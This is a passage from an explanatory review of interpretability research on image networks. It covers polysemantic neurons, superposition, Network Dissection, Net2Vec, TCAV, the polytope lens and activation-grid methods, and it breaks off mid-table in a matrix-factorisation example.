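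The facets may come partly from the starting images, which seem to strongly influence colours and layout. An average of 15 shop fronts, for example, already looks faintly like a shop front before the search begins. But some of the experiments suggest that the network does more than sharpen the starting image. Searches that started from a stuffed or cut-open pepper produced whole peppers. The "ostrich" unit also responded to lizards and leopards, but searches that started from averages of other animals often produced ostriches instead. Nguyen and colleagues chose ten clusters by hand, so the experiments don't show how many facets a unit has.

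### Pushing several images apart

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's approach in 2017 needed no photographs. They optimised several images for the same unit at once and added a diversity term, which rewards the images for differing from one another. To compare two images, the method first computes a Gram matrix for each one from the activations in a chosen layer:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₓ,ᵧ aᵢ(x, y) · aⱼ(x, y)

Here aᵢ(x, y) is the activation of channel i at position (x, y). An entry is large when two channels are strongly active at the same positions. The diversity term is

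C = − Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} (vec Gₐ · vec G_b) / (‖vec Gₐ‖ ‖vec G_b‖)

where a and b now label images, and vec writes a matrix out as one long list. Each fraction is the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. The search maximises C together with the unit's activation.

Consider a layer with two channels and two positions. In image A, channel 1 has activations (2, 0) and channel 2 has (1, 0), so both are active at the first position. In image B, channel 1 still has (2, 0), but channel 2 has (0, 1). Written as lists, the Gram matrices are (4, 2, 2, 1) for A and (4, 0, 0, 1) for B. Their cosine similarity is 17/(5 × 4.12) ≈ 0.82. If A's whole pattern moved to the second position, its Gram matrix would not change, so merely moving the same motif does not increase the search's reward.

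Without the diversity term, the visualisation of unit 143 in mixed4a had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. With the term, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to fur. The dataset examples supported this interpretation, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

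A drawback of the diversity term is that it rewards any difference between images that leaves the activation high, even if the difference is irrelevant to what the unit detects. *Feature Visualization* reports that unrelated details such as eyes can appear, and that the images can differ in unnatural ways. For example, the pictures for the ball channel did not cleanly separate footballs from golf balls and tennis balls. The term would also produce varied images for a unit with only one facet, so dataset examples are still needed to check that a supposed facet occurs in photographs.

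### Mixed pictures in the hidden layers

Nguyen and colleagues found neurons in AlexNet's two hidden fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, that responded to seemingly unrelated things. The visualisation of one fc6 neuron looked like a turtle wearing goggles. The 15 images that activated it most strongly included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, which suggested that it detected "something underwater". But its top 1,000 images also included clusters containing bells, human faces and trucks.

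The search still produced the turtle with goggles when it started from an average of faces or cars. For another fc6 neuron, it kept producing a yellow dog combined with a bathtub, even though one of the starting images showed a photocopier. So the multifaceted method failed on the neurons whose photographs varied most.

Nguyen and colleagues left several explanations open. The clusters may not have been pure enough. The neuron may respond to an abstract idea, to a round outline like a pair of goggles, or to several unrelated things. It may also be a small part of a pattern spread over many neurons. They tried to decide between these explanations using deconvolution and an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation. The deconvolutions were too noisy to help. The attribution maps highlighted the outlines of divers and sharks, but also of bells, heads and car wheels, which fits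 more than one explanation.

### Several meanings, or one that people have missed?

The round-outline explanation is a general problem for claims of polysemanticity. A unit's photographs may look unrelated only because the viewer is sorting them by object. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a mop-like feature that one ResNet50 uses to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. The photographs suggest that the feature responds to a single texture, although the class names alone would suggest two meanings.

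A similar mistake can occur with language models. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons in GPT-2 that respond to a particular word form. About two thirds responded regardless of the word's sense, and only 0.1% were selective for a sense. A measure that counts senses would classify such a neuron as polysemantic, although it detects only the word. A neuron can also be wrongly called monosemantic, since a broad enough label can cover almost any mixture. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that a higher-level concept can sometimes unite two apparent meanings, so the boundary between one meaning and several isn't always clear.

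Olah and colleagues argue that the things unit 55 of mixed4e responds to have no hidden common factor. By 2020 they described these as cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The unit's optimised images contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a shape that cats and cars share. If the unit responded to a shared shape, there would be no reason for whiskers to appear in these images. Showing the unit whiskers and car fronts separately, with the rest of the object covered, would test the argument more directly.

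### Storing more features than neurons

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions in activation space. A feature is something the network detects, such as the front of a car.

Take a layer with two neurons that stores three features:

- cat faces along (1, 0)
- strawberries along (0, 1)
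- car fronts along (0.71, 0.71)

The first neuron is active for cat faces and for car fronts, so it is polysemantic, even though each feature has a direction of its own. The second neuron is active for strawberries and car fronts. A later layer can look for any feature by taking the weighted sum of the two activations along that feature's direction:

| In the photograph | Activations | Cat reading | Strawberry reading | Car reading |
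|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Strawberry | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Car | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Cat and strawberry | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

The readings of 0.71 are interference caused by the overlap between directions. If the later layer subtracts 0.75 from every reading and applies a ReLU, the interference disappears in the first three rows and only the correct feature remains. This fails in the last row because a cat and a strawberry together give the same activations as a strong car.

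That error is rare if the features themselves are rare. Suppose each feature appears independently in one photograph in a hundred, always at strength 1. A network that uses its two neurons only for cats and strawberries misses every car, so it is wrong on 1% of photographs. The overlapping version is wrong only when a cat and a strawberry appear without a car, which happens in about one photograph in 10,000. When all three appear, the readings are correct. If each feature appeared in half of all photographs, the overlapping version would be wrong on one in eight. It is also less reliable when strengths vary, because a cat at strength 2 gives a car reading of 1.4, which the later layer would treat as a car.

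This calculation shows only that superposition can be worthwhile. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that it does occur in small trained networks. They studied phase changes, which are abrupt switches in how a network stores a feature, and found that the overlapping directions form regular geometric arrangements. They also trained a network to compute absolute values and showed that it can calculate with features in superposition without first separating them. Finally, they found evidence linking superposition to adversarial examples, which is plausible because a small push along one direction also shifts the readings for every feature that overlaps with it.

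Researchers know which features went into a toy network, but they have no such list for GoogLeNet. A GoogLeNet unit that responds to both cats and cars is therefore consistent with superposition but doesn't prove it. Recovering a separate direction for each meaning, as sparse autoencoders try to do, would be stronger evidence.

### Other causes

A shortage of neurons may not be the only cause of polysemanticity. According to *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that a network's random starting weights can make neurons polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for every feature. For example, a neuron might by chance start out slightly sensitive to both cats and cars, and training might then strengthen both responses. Adding neurons would relieve a shortage, but it might not prevent polysemanticity caused by the starting weights.

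Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, mention two other possible causes of polysemanticity: noise during training and an L1 penalty, which increases the training loss in proportion to the size of certain numbers in the network. Their only citation is a 1995 article on training with noise, so the support is thin. The suggestion about L1 also seems to conflict with the results of Dreyer and colleagues, whose networks became less polysemantic when training included an L1 penalty on activations. The effect may depend on the network or on which numbers the penalty covers.

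### How common are polysemantic neurons?

Recent studies of vision networks have measured how polysemantic neurons are rather than counting the polysemantic ones. Dreyer and colleagues took the images that most activate a unit, used a large pretrained vision model to represent each image as a vector, and split the vectors into two clusters. The unit's score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two clusters, so less similar clusters give a higher score.

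In user studies with more than 218 participants, the paper's interpretability measures agreed fairly well with human judgements (correlations above 0.74). This makes the score more credible as a measure of how mixed a set of images looks. But the scoring method always divides the images into two clusters, so the ball channel could get a moderately high score just because footballs and golf balls look different. The score can't reliably separate facets from unrelated meanings, because it depends on which images the pretrained model treats as similar.

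Among ImageNet networks, the narrow ResNet18 had more polysemantic units in its second-to-last layer than wider networks such as ResNet101. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that ResNet18 may have too few neurons to give each feature its own, which would fit the superposition hypothesis. Vision transformers also scored as more polysemantic, and the researchers attribute this to the lack of ReLUs in many parts of those networks. Width can't be the whole explanation, because the units of a more extensively trained ResNet50 were easier to interpret than those of an ordinary ResNet50.

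Gupta and Kumar tried to measure polysemanticity more strictly in ResNet-50. For each channel, they clustered the 50 patches that activated it most, then multiplied three scores: how well separated the clusters were, how closely they matched the class labels, and how distinctly CLIP could name them. Channels in the last stage of the network scored higher than those in the stage before it, with a median above the earlier stage's 75th percentile.

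There are two reasons to treat this result with caution. To check that the clusters were not due to chance, Gupta and Kumar compared them with randomly rotated copies of the same points. Rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the copies should cluster exactly as well as the originals, and the comparison can't show that the clusters are real. The naming score also depended heavily on which model supplied the names, and scores from two versions of CLIP had a correlation of only about 0.21.

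Gupta and Kumar did test ten high-scoring channels by replacing part of an image. A patch from the same cluster as the original raised the channel's activation, while one from the other cluster lowered it. They take this as evidence that the clusters are causally relevant. The result is odd for a polysemantic channel, though, because patches from both clusters had been among the 50 that activated it most. Perhaps the new patches didn't fit their surroundings.

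Neither study gives a percentage of polysemantic units, and any percentage would depend on how the researchers decided which units to count. The best-supported conclusion is that the proportion varies considerably with architecture and training.

### What a clean picture can hide

The two-neuron example also shows why activation maximisation can produce either a hybrid or a clean picture for the same neuron, depending on how the search limits the image. The first neuron's activation is c + 0.71k, where c is the strength of the cat in the image and k is the strength of the car. If the search limits the sum of squares, so that c² + k² = 1, the best image contains both, with c ≈ 0.82 and k ≈ 0.58. If cat and car compete for the same space, so that c + k = 1, the best image contains only the cat.

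A clean picture does not show that a neuron has one meaning. Nguyen and colleagues found that searches for images that activate certain hidden neurons kept producing a fairly coherent picture, such as an arch or a quail-like bird, although neurons in those layers tended to respond to a wide variety of images. A prior that favours realistic images could make the pictures more misleading. Photographs rarely show a cat's face merged with a car, so the prior would steer the search away from a hybrid that might have alerted the viewer that the neuron responds to both.

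Drawing many samples, as EnergyDPS does, helps only if the sampling doesn't favour high activations too strongly. Suppose cats and cars are equally common in photographs and activate the first neuron at 1 and 0.71 respectively. With the weighting exp(βs), cats would outnumber cars among the samples by about 1.3 to 1 at β = 1 and about 18 to 1 at β = 10. Taking only the top nine photographs favours high activations even more strongly.

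Ablation may not reveal the second meaning either. Setting the first neuron to zero removes the cat signal and changes the car's activations from (0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71). The car reading then falls to 0.5, below the threshold of 0.75, so the network detects neither cats nor cars. A researcher who had seen only the cat picture and measured accuracy only on cats would find exactly the drop they would expect if the neuron detected only cats.

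## Are single neurons more meaningful than mixtures of neurons?

If a layer stores features along overlapping directions, there is no obvious reason to start with single neurons, since some mixture might be easier to interpret. The first two serious tests of this, in 2013 and 2017, seemed to produce opposite results.

### Random mixtures that look just as good

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) questioned the habit of inspecting units one at a time. If φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations on image x, the images that most activate unit i are those that maximise φ(x) · eᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 for that unit and a 0 for every other. Szegedy and colleagues also looked for images that maximise φ(x) · v, where v is a random direction that mixes all the units.

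"Intriguing properties of neural networks" searched real images that the networks had not trained on, using the MNIST test set of handwritten digits for a small convolutional network and the ImageNet validation set for AlexNet. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a unit. They were also equally awkward to describe. One unit's top images were digits with a round stroke at the top or a straight one at the bottom, while one random direction's were digits with a straight stroke at the top or a round one at the bottom. The paper concluded that the unit axes are no better than random axes for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning seems to lie in the space as a whole.

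The evidence is a few rows of images, judged by eye, and almost any direction should produce consistent rows. If a layer gives similar activations to similar digits, the digits form clusters in activation space. The ten highest-scoring images out of 10,000 along a random direction will then mostly come from whichever cluster lies furthest along it. A consistent row therefore shows that the layer brings similar images together, but it is weak evidence that the network uses that particular direction as a unit. Szegedy and colleagues noted that their analysis doesn't explain the layer's behaviour on other inputs.

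### Scoring channels against a list of concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer's eye with a score. They assembled Broden, a collection of over 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears. The method treats each channel as if its job were to find those pixels:

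1. Run every image through the network and record the channel's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold T that only 0.5% of these activations exceed, so that P(a > T) = 0.005.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the photograph and mark the pixels where it exceeds T.
4. Compare the marked pixels M with the pixels L that carry a concept's label.

The comparison uses intersection over union, or IoU:

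IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

The numerator is the number of pixels in both sets and the denominator is the number in either set, each summed over the photographs. Suppose lamps cover 8,000 pixels, a channel marks 5,000, and 1,000 pixels are in both sets. The union is then 12,000 pixels and the IoU is about 0.083.

A channel counts as a detector if its IoU for some concept is above 0.04, which is a lenient cut-off. In the lamp example, a little over 500 shared pixels would be enough, even though about nine tenths of the area the channel marks would not be lamp. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. A channel that passes for several concepts is labelled with the highest-scoring one, and a layer's result is the number of different concepts among its labels.

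This tests what channels signal on real images. It uses far more of each channel's range than the top nine photographs do, but still only the top 0.5%.

### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues could use the score to test the 2013 claim that meaningful directions are everywhere. If the claim is right, a layer should contain about as many detectors after a random change of axes. If training instead aligns concepts with individual channels, the change should eliminate many detectors.

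Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of conv5, the fifth convolutional layer, in an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of place. The rotation replaces each channel with a mixture of all 256 while keeping the distances between images the same. The rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct concept detectors. In tests with partial rotations, the number of detectors fell as the rotation increased.

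A layer of two neurons shows what the rotation changes and what it leaves alone. Let the first neuron, a₁, detect lamps and the second, a₂, detect cars. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new readings:

r₁ = 0.71a₁ + 0.71a₂ and r₂ = −0.71a₁ + 0.71a₂

Suppose the next layer computes a "living room" score of 3a₁ − a₂. We can recover the original activations from the rotated readings, since a₁ = 0.71(r₁ − r₂) and a₂ = 0.71(r₁ + r₂). Substituting these lets us write the same score as 1.41r₁ − 2.83r₂.

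| In the photograph | Original neurons | Rotated neurons | "Living room" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | (2, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) | 6 |
| Car | (0, 2) | (1.41, 1.41) | −2 |
| Lamp and car | (2, 2) | (2.83, 0) | 4 |

The last column is the same whichever readings the next layer uses, so the rotation doesn't affect the network's output as long as the next layer's weights change to match. But the new neurons are worse detectors. The first doesn't distinguish a lamp from a car, and the second misses a car that stands next to a lamp. With 256 channels the mixing is much more thorough, because each channel's typical weight in a random mixture is about 1/√256, or one sixteenth.

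In general, if the rest of the network computes g and the rotation is Q, the modified network computes g(Qᵀr), where Qᵀ undoes the rotation. We therefore can't tell from accuracy whether individual neurons are meaningful.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked that a network can also learn to use rotated activations in a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They took an AlexNet that classified 365 kinds of place with 50.3% accuracy, froze its convolutional layers, and retrained the later layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with rotated ones. They also repeated the rotation test ten times each on this network and on one trained on ImageNet. Both lost many detectors, though the ImageNet network started with fewer.

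### How both findings can hold

Szegedy and colleagues looked at roughly ten images per direction. Network Dissection scores each channel on about 50,000 positions, the top 0.5% of some 10 million activations from 60,000 photographs with 13 × 13 positions each. A direction's top ten images can be consistent even when the images below them are not. Zhou and colleagues found this in one of their rotated directions. The top images for this mixture of channels all showed heads, but it overlapped less with labelled heads across the whole collection than the best single channel did.

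Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reached a similar view from looking at pictures. In *Feature Visualization* they report that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single neurons do. (The random directions they show are hand-picked.)

So the axes probably are special, at least in these networks. The usual explanation is the ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately. In the rotated example, a lamp gives the second neuron a value of −1.41. A ReLU applied after the rotation instead of before it would set that value to zero, leaving (1.41, 0), and the network would lose information. The ReLU can therefore lead training to favour some axes over others.

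This effect varies with how the network is built. Zhou and colleagues found noticeably fewer detectors in an AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, although its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% against 50.0%). They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. They also found many more detectors after tripling the number of channels in conv5, with almost no change in accuracy, but widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few. This fits the idea that some concepts have to share neurons when a layer has too few.

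Network Dissection can only label channels with concepts that are in its dataset, Broden. Human raters agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 channels in conv5. For these channels, they accepted 71% of the labels from Network Dissection and 91% of the labels that other people had written. The gap was wider in the first layer, at 37% and 82%, because Broden has few words for the strokes and gradients found there. For one channel that a person had labelled "horizontal lines", Network Dissection chose "crosswalk". Broden also merges labels that differ only in position, such as the left and right legs of a cat, so it would be a poor test of a channel that responds only to heads facing right.

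The raters judged only single channels. A rotated direction might respond to something that people would recognise but Broden doesn't label, and the method would count that direction as uninterpretable. This is unlikely to explain a drop of 80%, because unlabelled concepts lower the score of single channels too.

A larger limitation is that the rotation test shows only that neurons are more meaningful than random mixtures. Hardly anyone thinks that a network's features lie along random directions, so a comparison with mixtures chosen for a reason would be more interesting.

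### Adding neurons together

The first good pictures of chosen mixtures came from adding units together. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a unit that responds to black-and-white images to one that responds to mosaics, and optimising for the sum produced a black-and-white mosaic. They paired other units in the same way to see how two patterns combine in one image.

They also moved gradually from one unit to another. For two channels with activations a₁ and a₂, the objective is

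(1 − t)a₁(x) + ta₂(x)

with a separate image for each value of t between 0 and 1. At t = 0.25, for example, the first channel's gradient counts three times as much as the second's. Separate searches would put similar shapes in different places, which makes the sequence hard to follow. To line them up, the method adds a small reward for similar activations in lower layers and builds each image partly from components that all the images share.

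A picture of a mixture, like a picture of a single unit, shows only what activates it. A researcher could make an equally attractive picture for a pair of channels that the network never combines. The alignment reward can also make the transition between two units look smoother than it would otherwise.

GoogLeNet's mixed4d layer has 528 channels, which form 139,128 possible pairs even if both channels in a pair are always weighted equally. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions" and weren't sure that especially meaningful ones existed. They added that a real image involves hundreds of directions at once, while interpolation shows how only a few interact.

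### Learning a direction from labels

One way to choose a direction is to start with a concept and let labelled images determine the weights. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, did this with the Broden labels, mostly on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They marked each channel's strongest 0.5% of activations, as in Network Dissection, and then learned one weight per channel:

M(x) = σ( Σₖ wₖ · [Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] )

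The bracket is 1 at positions where channel k exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Fong and Vedaldi predicted that the concept was present wherever M(x) was above one half, which happens when the weights of the active channels add up to more than zero. They trained a separate set of weights for each of 682 concepts. In a second task, they predicted only whether a concept appears anywhere in the image, using each channel's average activation without a threshold.

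Here is the share of concepts for which the learned mixture did at least as well as the best single channel on new images:

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept's pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting it anywhere in the image | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

A mixture has an unfair advantage over a single channel, because a single channel is a mixture with only one nonzero weight. Single channels did better mostly on concepts with few training examples, where the mixture's extra weights led to overfitting, or on very small objects. Of the 133 conv5 concepts for which the mixture did worse on the second task, 103 had at most 20 positive examples.

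The threshold also limits how well single channels can score on the first task. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers about 9% of the pixels, while a channel marks only 0.5% of them. Even a perfect colour detector would have an IoU of at most 0.5/9, or about 0.055. A mixture can exceed this limit because different channels mark different areas. That may be why colour scores improved by up to four times and needed 128 channels to reach their best. The second task has no such limit, so its results are better evidence that mixtures carry more information about a concept than single channels do.

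For most kinds of concept, the mixtures needed only some of the layer's channels. In marking pixels, performance in conv5 peaked at 8 channels for materials and parts and 16 for objects. In the second task, performance for most categories levelled off by about 50 channels. Channels that did well alone, which are the ones Network Dissection would pick out, also tended to get larger weights in the mixtures. This correlation was significant for 82% of concepts in conv5.

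Channels also served several concepts. One conv5 channel seemed to respond to the torsos of farm animals, and it helped to find sheep, horses and cows. It looks more like a detector for a shared body part than a mixture of unrelated meanings. In the first layer, around 15% of the channels were each the best single choice for at least 20 concepts.

To look beyond the top images, Fong and Vedaldi ranked the photographs of a concept by how well the predicted area overlapped the label, left out those with no overlap, and showed one from each tenth of the range. For dogs and aeroplanes, the mixture's predictions made sense for most photographs, even near the bottom, while the best single channel's predictions made sense only near the top. On many photographs, that channel never passed its threshold.

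Each concept's list of weights defines a direction, so we can compare concepts by the angle between their directions. On the first task, the closest concept to "dog" was "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.81, followed by "horse". On the second task, the closest were "muzzle" and "paw", so a concept's direction depends on the task used to train it.

The arithmetic is fun but not very convincing. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" came closest to "sky", but with a cosine similarity of only 0.17. The best match among 682 random directions in a 256-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of about 0.2. Still, it seems unlikely that "sky" would be the best match by luck.

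### Concepts defined by a folder of photographs

Concepts don't have to come from Broden's list. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let a user define a concept by collecting example images, say of striped things, along with some random images. They record a layer's activations for both sets and fit a linear classifier, which separates the sets with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the concept examples.

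For concepts such as "corgi" and "knitted texture", activation maximisation along the vector produced pictures that resembled the concept, though the resemblance is easier to see if the viewer knows the label, as with the class pictures of 2013. Sorting photographs by their similarity to a vector was more revealing. When Kim and colleagues sorted images of stripes by a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first. The vector evidently represented the clothes in the example photographs as well as, or instead of, anything about CEOs.

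A successful fit is weak evidence that a layer represents the concept. The method uses all 103,488 activations that GoogLeNet's mixed4d layer gives per image. In a space that large, a flat boundary can almost always separate 30 photographs from another 30, even if they were divided at random. Kim and colleagues warn that random images also produce a vector, so they measured the classifiers' accuracy on photographs not used for fitting. Colours were easy to separate in every layer, while objects became easier to separate in later layers.

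A classifier's high accuracy on new photographs shows that the layer contains information about the concept, but the rest of the network may not use that information. For example, the layer after the two-neuron layer might use only the lamp neuron. A classifier could still detect "car" perfectly from the second neuron, but the car would have no effect on the network's output.

Kim and colleagues' main contribution was a test of whether the network's answer is sensitive to the direction. For one photograph x, they compute

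S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

where ∇h is the gradient of a class score with respect to the layer's activations, and v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 0.3 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a small step towards the concept would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the share of a class's photographs for which S is positive. To weed out meaningless vectors, they refit the direction many times, typically 500, with different random images. They keep the concept only if the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

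Stripes came out as important for "zebra", red for "fire engine" and huskies for "dogsled". Repeated fits ruled out "dotted", which had also seemed important for "zebra" in mixed4a, an early layer of GoogLeNet.

The method also quantifies the earlier dumbbell observation in *Inceptionism*. Using 30 search-engine photographs per concept, Kim and colleagues found that arms mattered more to the "dumbbell" class than the other concepts they tried did. This supports the claim that the network uses arms as evidence for dumbbells.

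The best evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment where the answer was roughly known. Kim and colleagues trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a caption written across them, using a different proportion of wrong captions for each network. They then removed the captions to test how much each network relied on them. Accuracy on cabs stayed high for all four networks, while accuracy on cucumbers was higher for networks trained with less reliable captions. In both classes, the TCAV scores for the image concept followed the same pattern as accuracy.

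That does test whether the network uses a direction, although it covers only a few networks and two sharply different concepts. The score is still cruder than removing something from the network. It counts only the sign of S, so a direction that raises the class score by a tiny amount on every photograph gets a perfect 1, while one with a large effect on 40% of them gets 0.4. A step along v may also lead to activations that no photograph produces. If the "arms" vector also represents bare skin or gym equipment, as the "CEO" vector represented suits, the class score may be sensitive to those instead of to arms.

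The two learned methods suggest that neither single neurons nor mixtures are more meaningful in every case. Neurons in these networks are easier to interpret than random directions, but a mixture fitted to a concept usually identifies it better than any single neuron does. Both methods need someone to name the concept first, so they miss anything the network has learned that nobody thought to label. Fong and Vedaldi also point out that their mixtures are linear, and a concept might need a nonlinear combination of neurons.

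### Are directions the wrong unit too?

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) develop that last worry in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. If a direction stands for a feature and its length stands for the feature's strength, then doubling every activation in a layer should strengthen the features without changing them. This sometimes fails in GoogLeNet. When they scaled up the activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network's answer changed to "cheetah".

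The constant terms inside neurons can cause this. Suppose one later neuron, max(0, a₁ − 3), supports "cheetah" and another, max(0, a₂), supports "cougar". The activations (2, 1) give 0 for cheetah and 1 for cougar. Multiplying the activations by ten, to (20, 10), gives 17 for cheetah and 10 for cougar. This keeps the direction in the first layer the same but switches on the cheetah neuron.

Each ReLU neuron divides the activation space below it into two regions, one where the neuron is on and one where it is off. Two neurons usually divide the space into four regions, and many neurons divide it into a vast number of flat-sided regions called polytopes. Inside one region, the pattern of on and off neurons stays the same, so the rest of the network reduces to a single weighted sum plus a constant for each output. Black and colleagues call this pattern a spline code, and propose groups of neighbouring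 regions as the basic unit of meaning.

They tested three predictions:

- Small regions of activation space should have one meaning even where directions have several. They grouped similar activation vectors from GoogLeNet and from the language model GPT-2, and most groups had a single theme, such as one type of animal. Grouping by spline codes also worked.
- More boundaries should separate images of different classes than images of the same class. They counted the neurons that differed between two spline codes and divided by the distance between the activations. The result was higher for different classes. The difference was small, but it grew in later layers and did not appear in an untrained network.
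- As activations grow or shrink, the network's answer should change where boundaries are dense. This mostly failed. The boundaries were densest about halfway between the original activations and zero, but the answer also changed when the activations grew very large, where boundaries were sparse.

The first result is weaker evidence against directions than it seems. Black and colleagues also used a standard technique to break activations into a few components, and found that these directions were largely monosemantic too, in both networks. Their version of GoogLeNet included batch normalisation, which the original lacks and which Zhou and colleagues had linked to fewer interpretable channels in AlexNet, so it may be a slightly unfair example of how mixed single neurons are.

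A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* replied that the case for directions never assumed a linear network. On this view, researchers read directions after a ReLU, and the nonlinear steps in between turn one set of meaningful directions into another. The commenter added that every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so their existence can't show that they are the right way to describe what a network has learned.

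The same discussion revealed a gap in the first experiment. Black and colleagues had grouped whole activation vectors, and similar images can be expected to have similar vectors. A stronger test, which they did not report doing, would take one direction with several meanings, reduce each image to its value along that direction, and check whether separate ranges of values had separate meanings.

They answered that meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes can coexist. For instance, if every boundary passed through zero, scaling an activation would never move it across one, and a polytope would behave much like a direction. This matches the cougar example, where the problem disappears without the constant of 3.

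Another commenter asked how polytopes could help describe a photograph of a duck on a sunny day. With directions, the network can add "sunny" to "duck", but with groups of whole activation vectors, it isn't clear how to separate the two. For 100 animals and 10 kinds of weather, directions need 110 entries, whereas a list of combinations needs 1,000. Black and colleagues agreed that this was a major unsolved problem and suggested looking for directions among the spline codes instead, though they expected that adding such directions together would often fail. In the paper itself, they say they are "not sure" that the gains from polytopes outweigh the drawbacks.

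For now, the objection is a better reason to interpret directions within limits than to replace them. A direction may keep its meaning only over the range of activations that real photographs produce, so a visualisation optimised far beyond that range could show something other than what the direction means for real photographs.

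## How are neurons within a layer grouped?

Net2Vec and TCAV need a person to name a concept before they can find its direction. Researchers can also look for neurons that tend to be active together, which requires no labels.

Neurons are grouped partly because a layer has far too many activations to inspect one by one. A single photograph produces 103,488 in mixed4d. Summing each channel over all positions reduces these to 528 totals, which show that the floppy-ear channel is active but not where the ear is. Summing each position over all channels gives 196 totals, which show a strong response at the dog's head but don't separate the ear from the snout. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that there are probably better ways to group activations, because many channels and positions vary together while others do very little.

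### A picture for every position

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues started with a "semantic dictionary", which lists the channels at one position in a photograph from most to least active and shows each channel's optimised picture instead of its number. At the edge of a Labrador's ear, the list might begin with a floppy ear and then fur. They preferred pictures to words because a word such as "ear" doesn't distinguish between GoogLeNet's several floppy-ear channels, and because some patterns have no name, such as the glittering column of sunlight reflected on rippling water.

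A semantic dictionary is only as reliable as its pictures, so the researchers suggest showing several varied pictures for polysemantic channels.

An activation grid shows one picture for the combination of all channels at each of 196 positions. Each picture is optimised for the direction v formed by the 528 activations at that position. The pictures are arranged to match the photograph, and each can be scaled by the length of v to show how strong the response was. Grids for early layers like mixed3a show edges, while those for mixed4d show object parts.

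The usual objective for a direction is h · v, where h lists the activations that the optimised image produces at one position. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, got better pictures by multiplying this by a power of the cosine similarity between h and v:

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

For example, v = (1, 1) is an equal mixture of two channels. An image with h = (4, 0) activates only the first channel and has a dot product of 4, while an image with h = (1.8, 1.8) activates both equally and has a dot product of 3.6. The first image therefore scores higher under the ordinary objective, although it leaves out half of the mixture. With n = 1, the new objective multiplies the dot products by the cosine similarities, 0.71 and 1, which gives 2.8 and 3.6, so the second image scores higher.

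An activation grid still has 196 pictures per photograph, and each one blends everything the layer detected at its position.

### Factorising one photograph

To get fewer and cleaner pieces, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues turned to matrix factorisation. They flattened the cube of activations into a matrix A, with one row for each position and one column for each channel, and approximated it as a product:

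A ≈ UW

Each row of W lists how much of each channel one group contains. Each column of U gives one group's strength at every position. The method looks for the U and W that minimise ‖A − UW‖², the sum of the squared errors. In non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), neither U nor W may contain a negative number.

Here is a photograph with three positions and a layer with three channels:

| Position | Ear channel | Fur channel | Grass channel | Strength of group 1 | Strength of group 2 |
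|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip of the ear | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Middle of the ear | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Lawn | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

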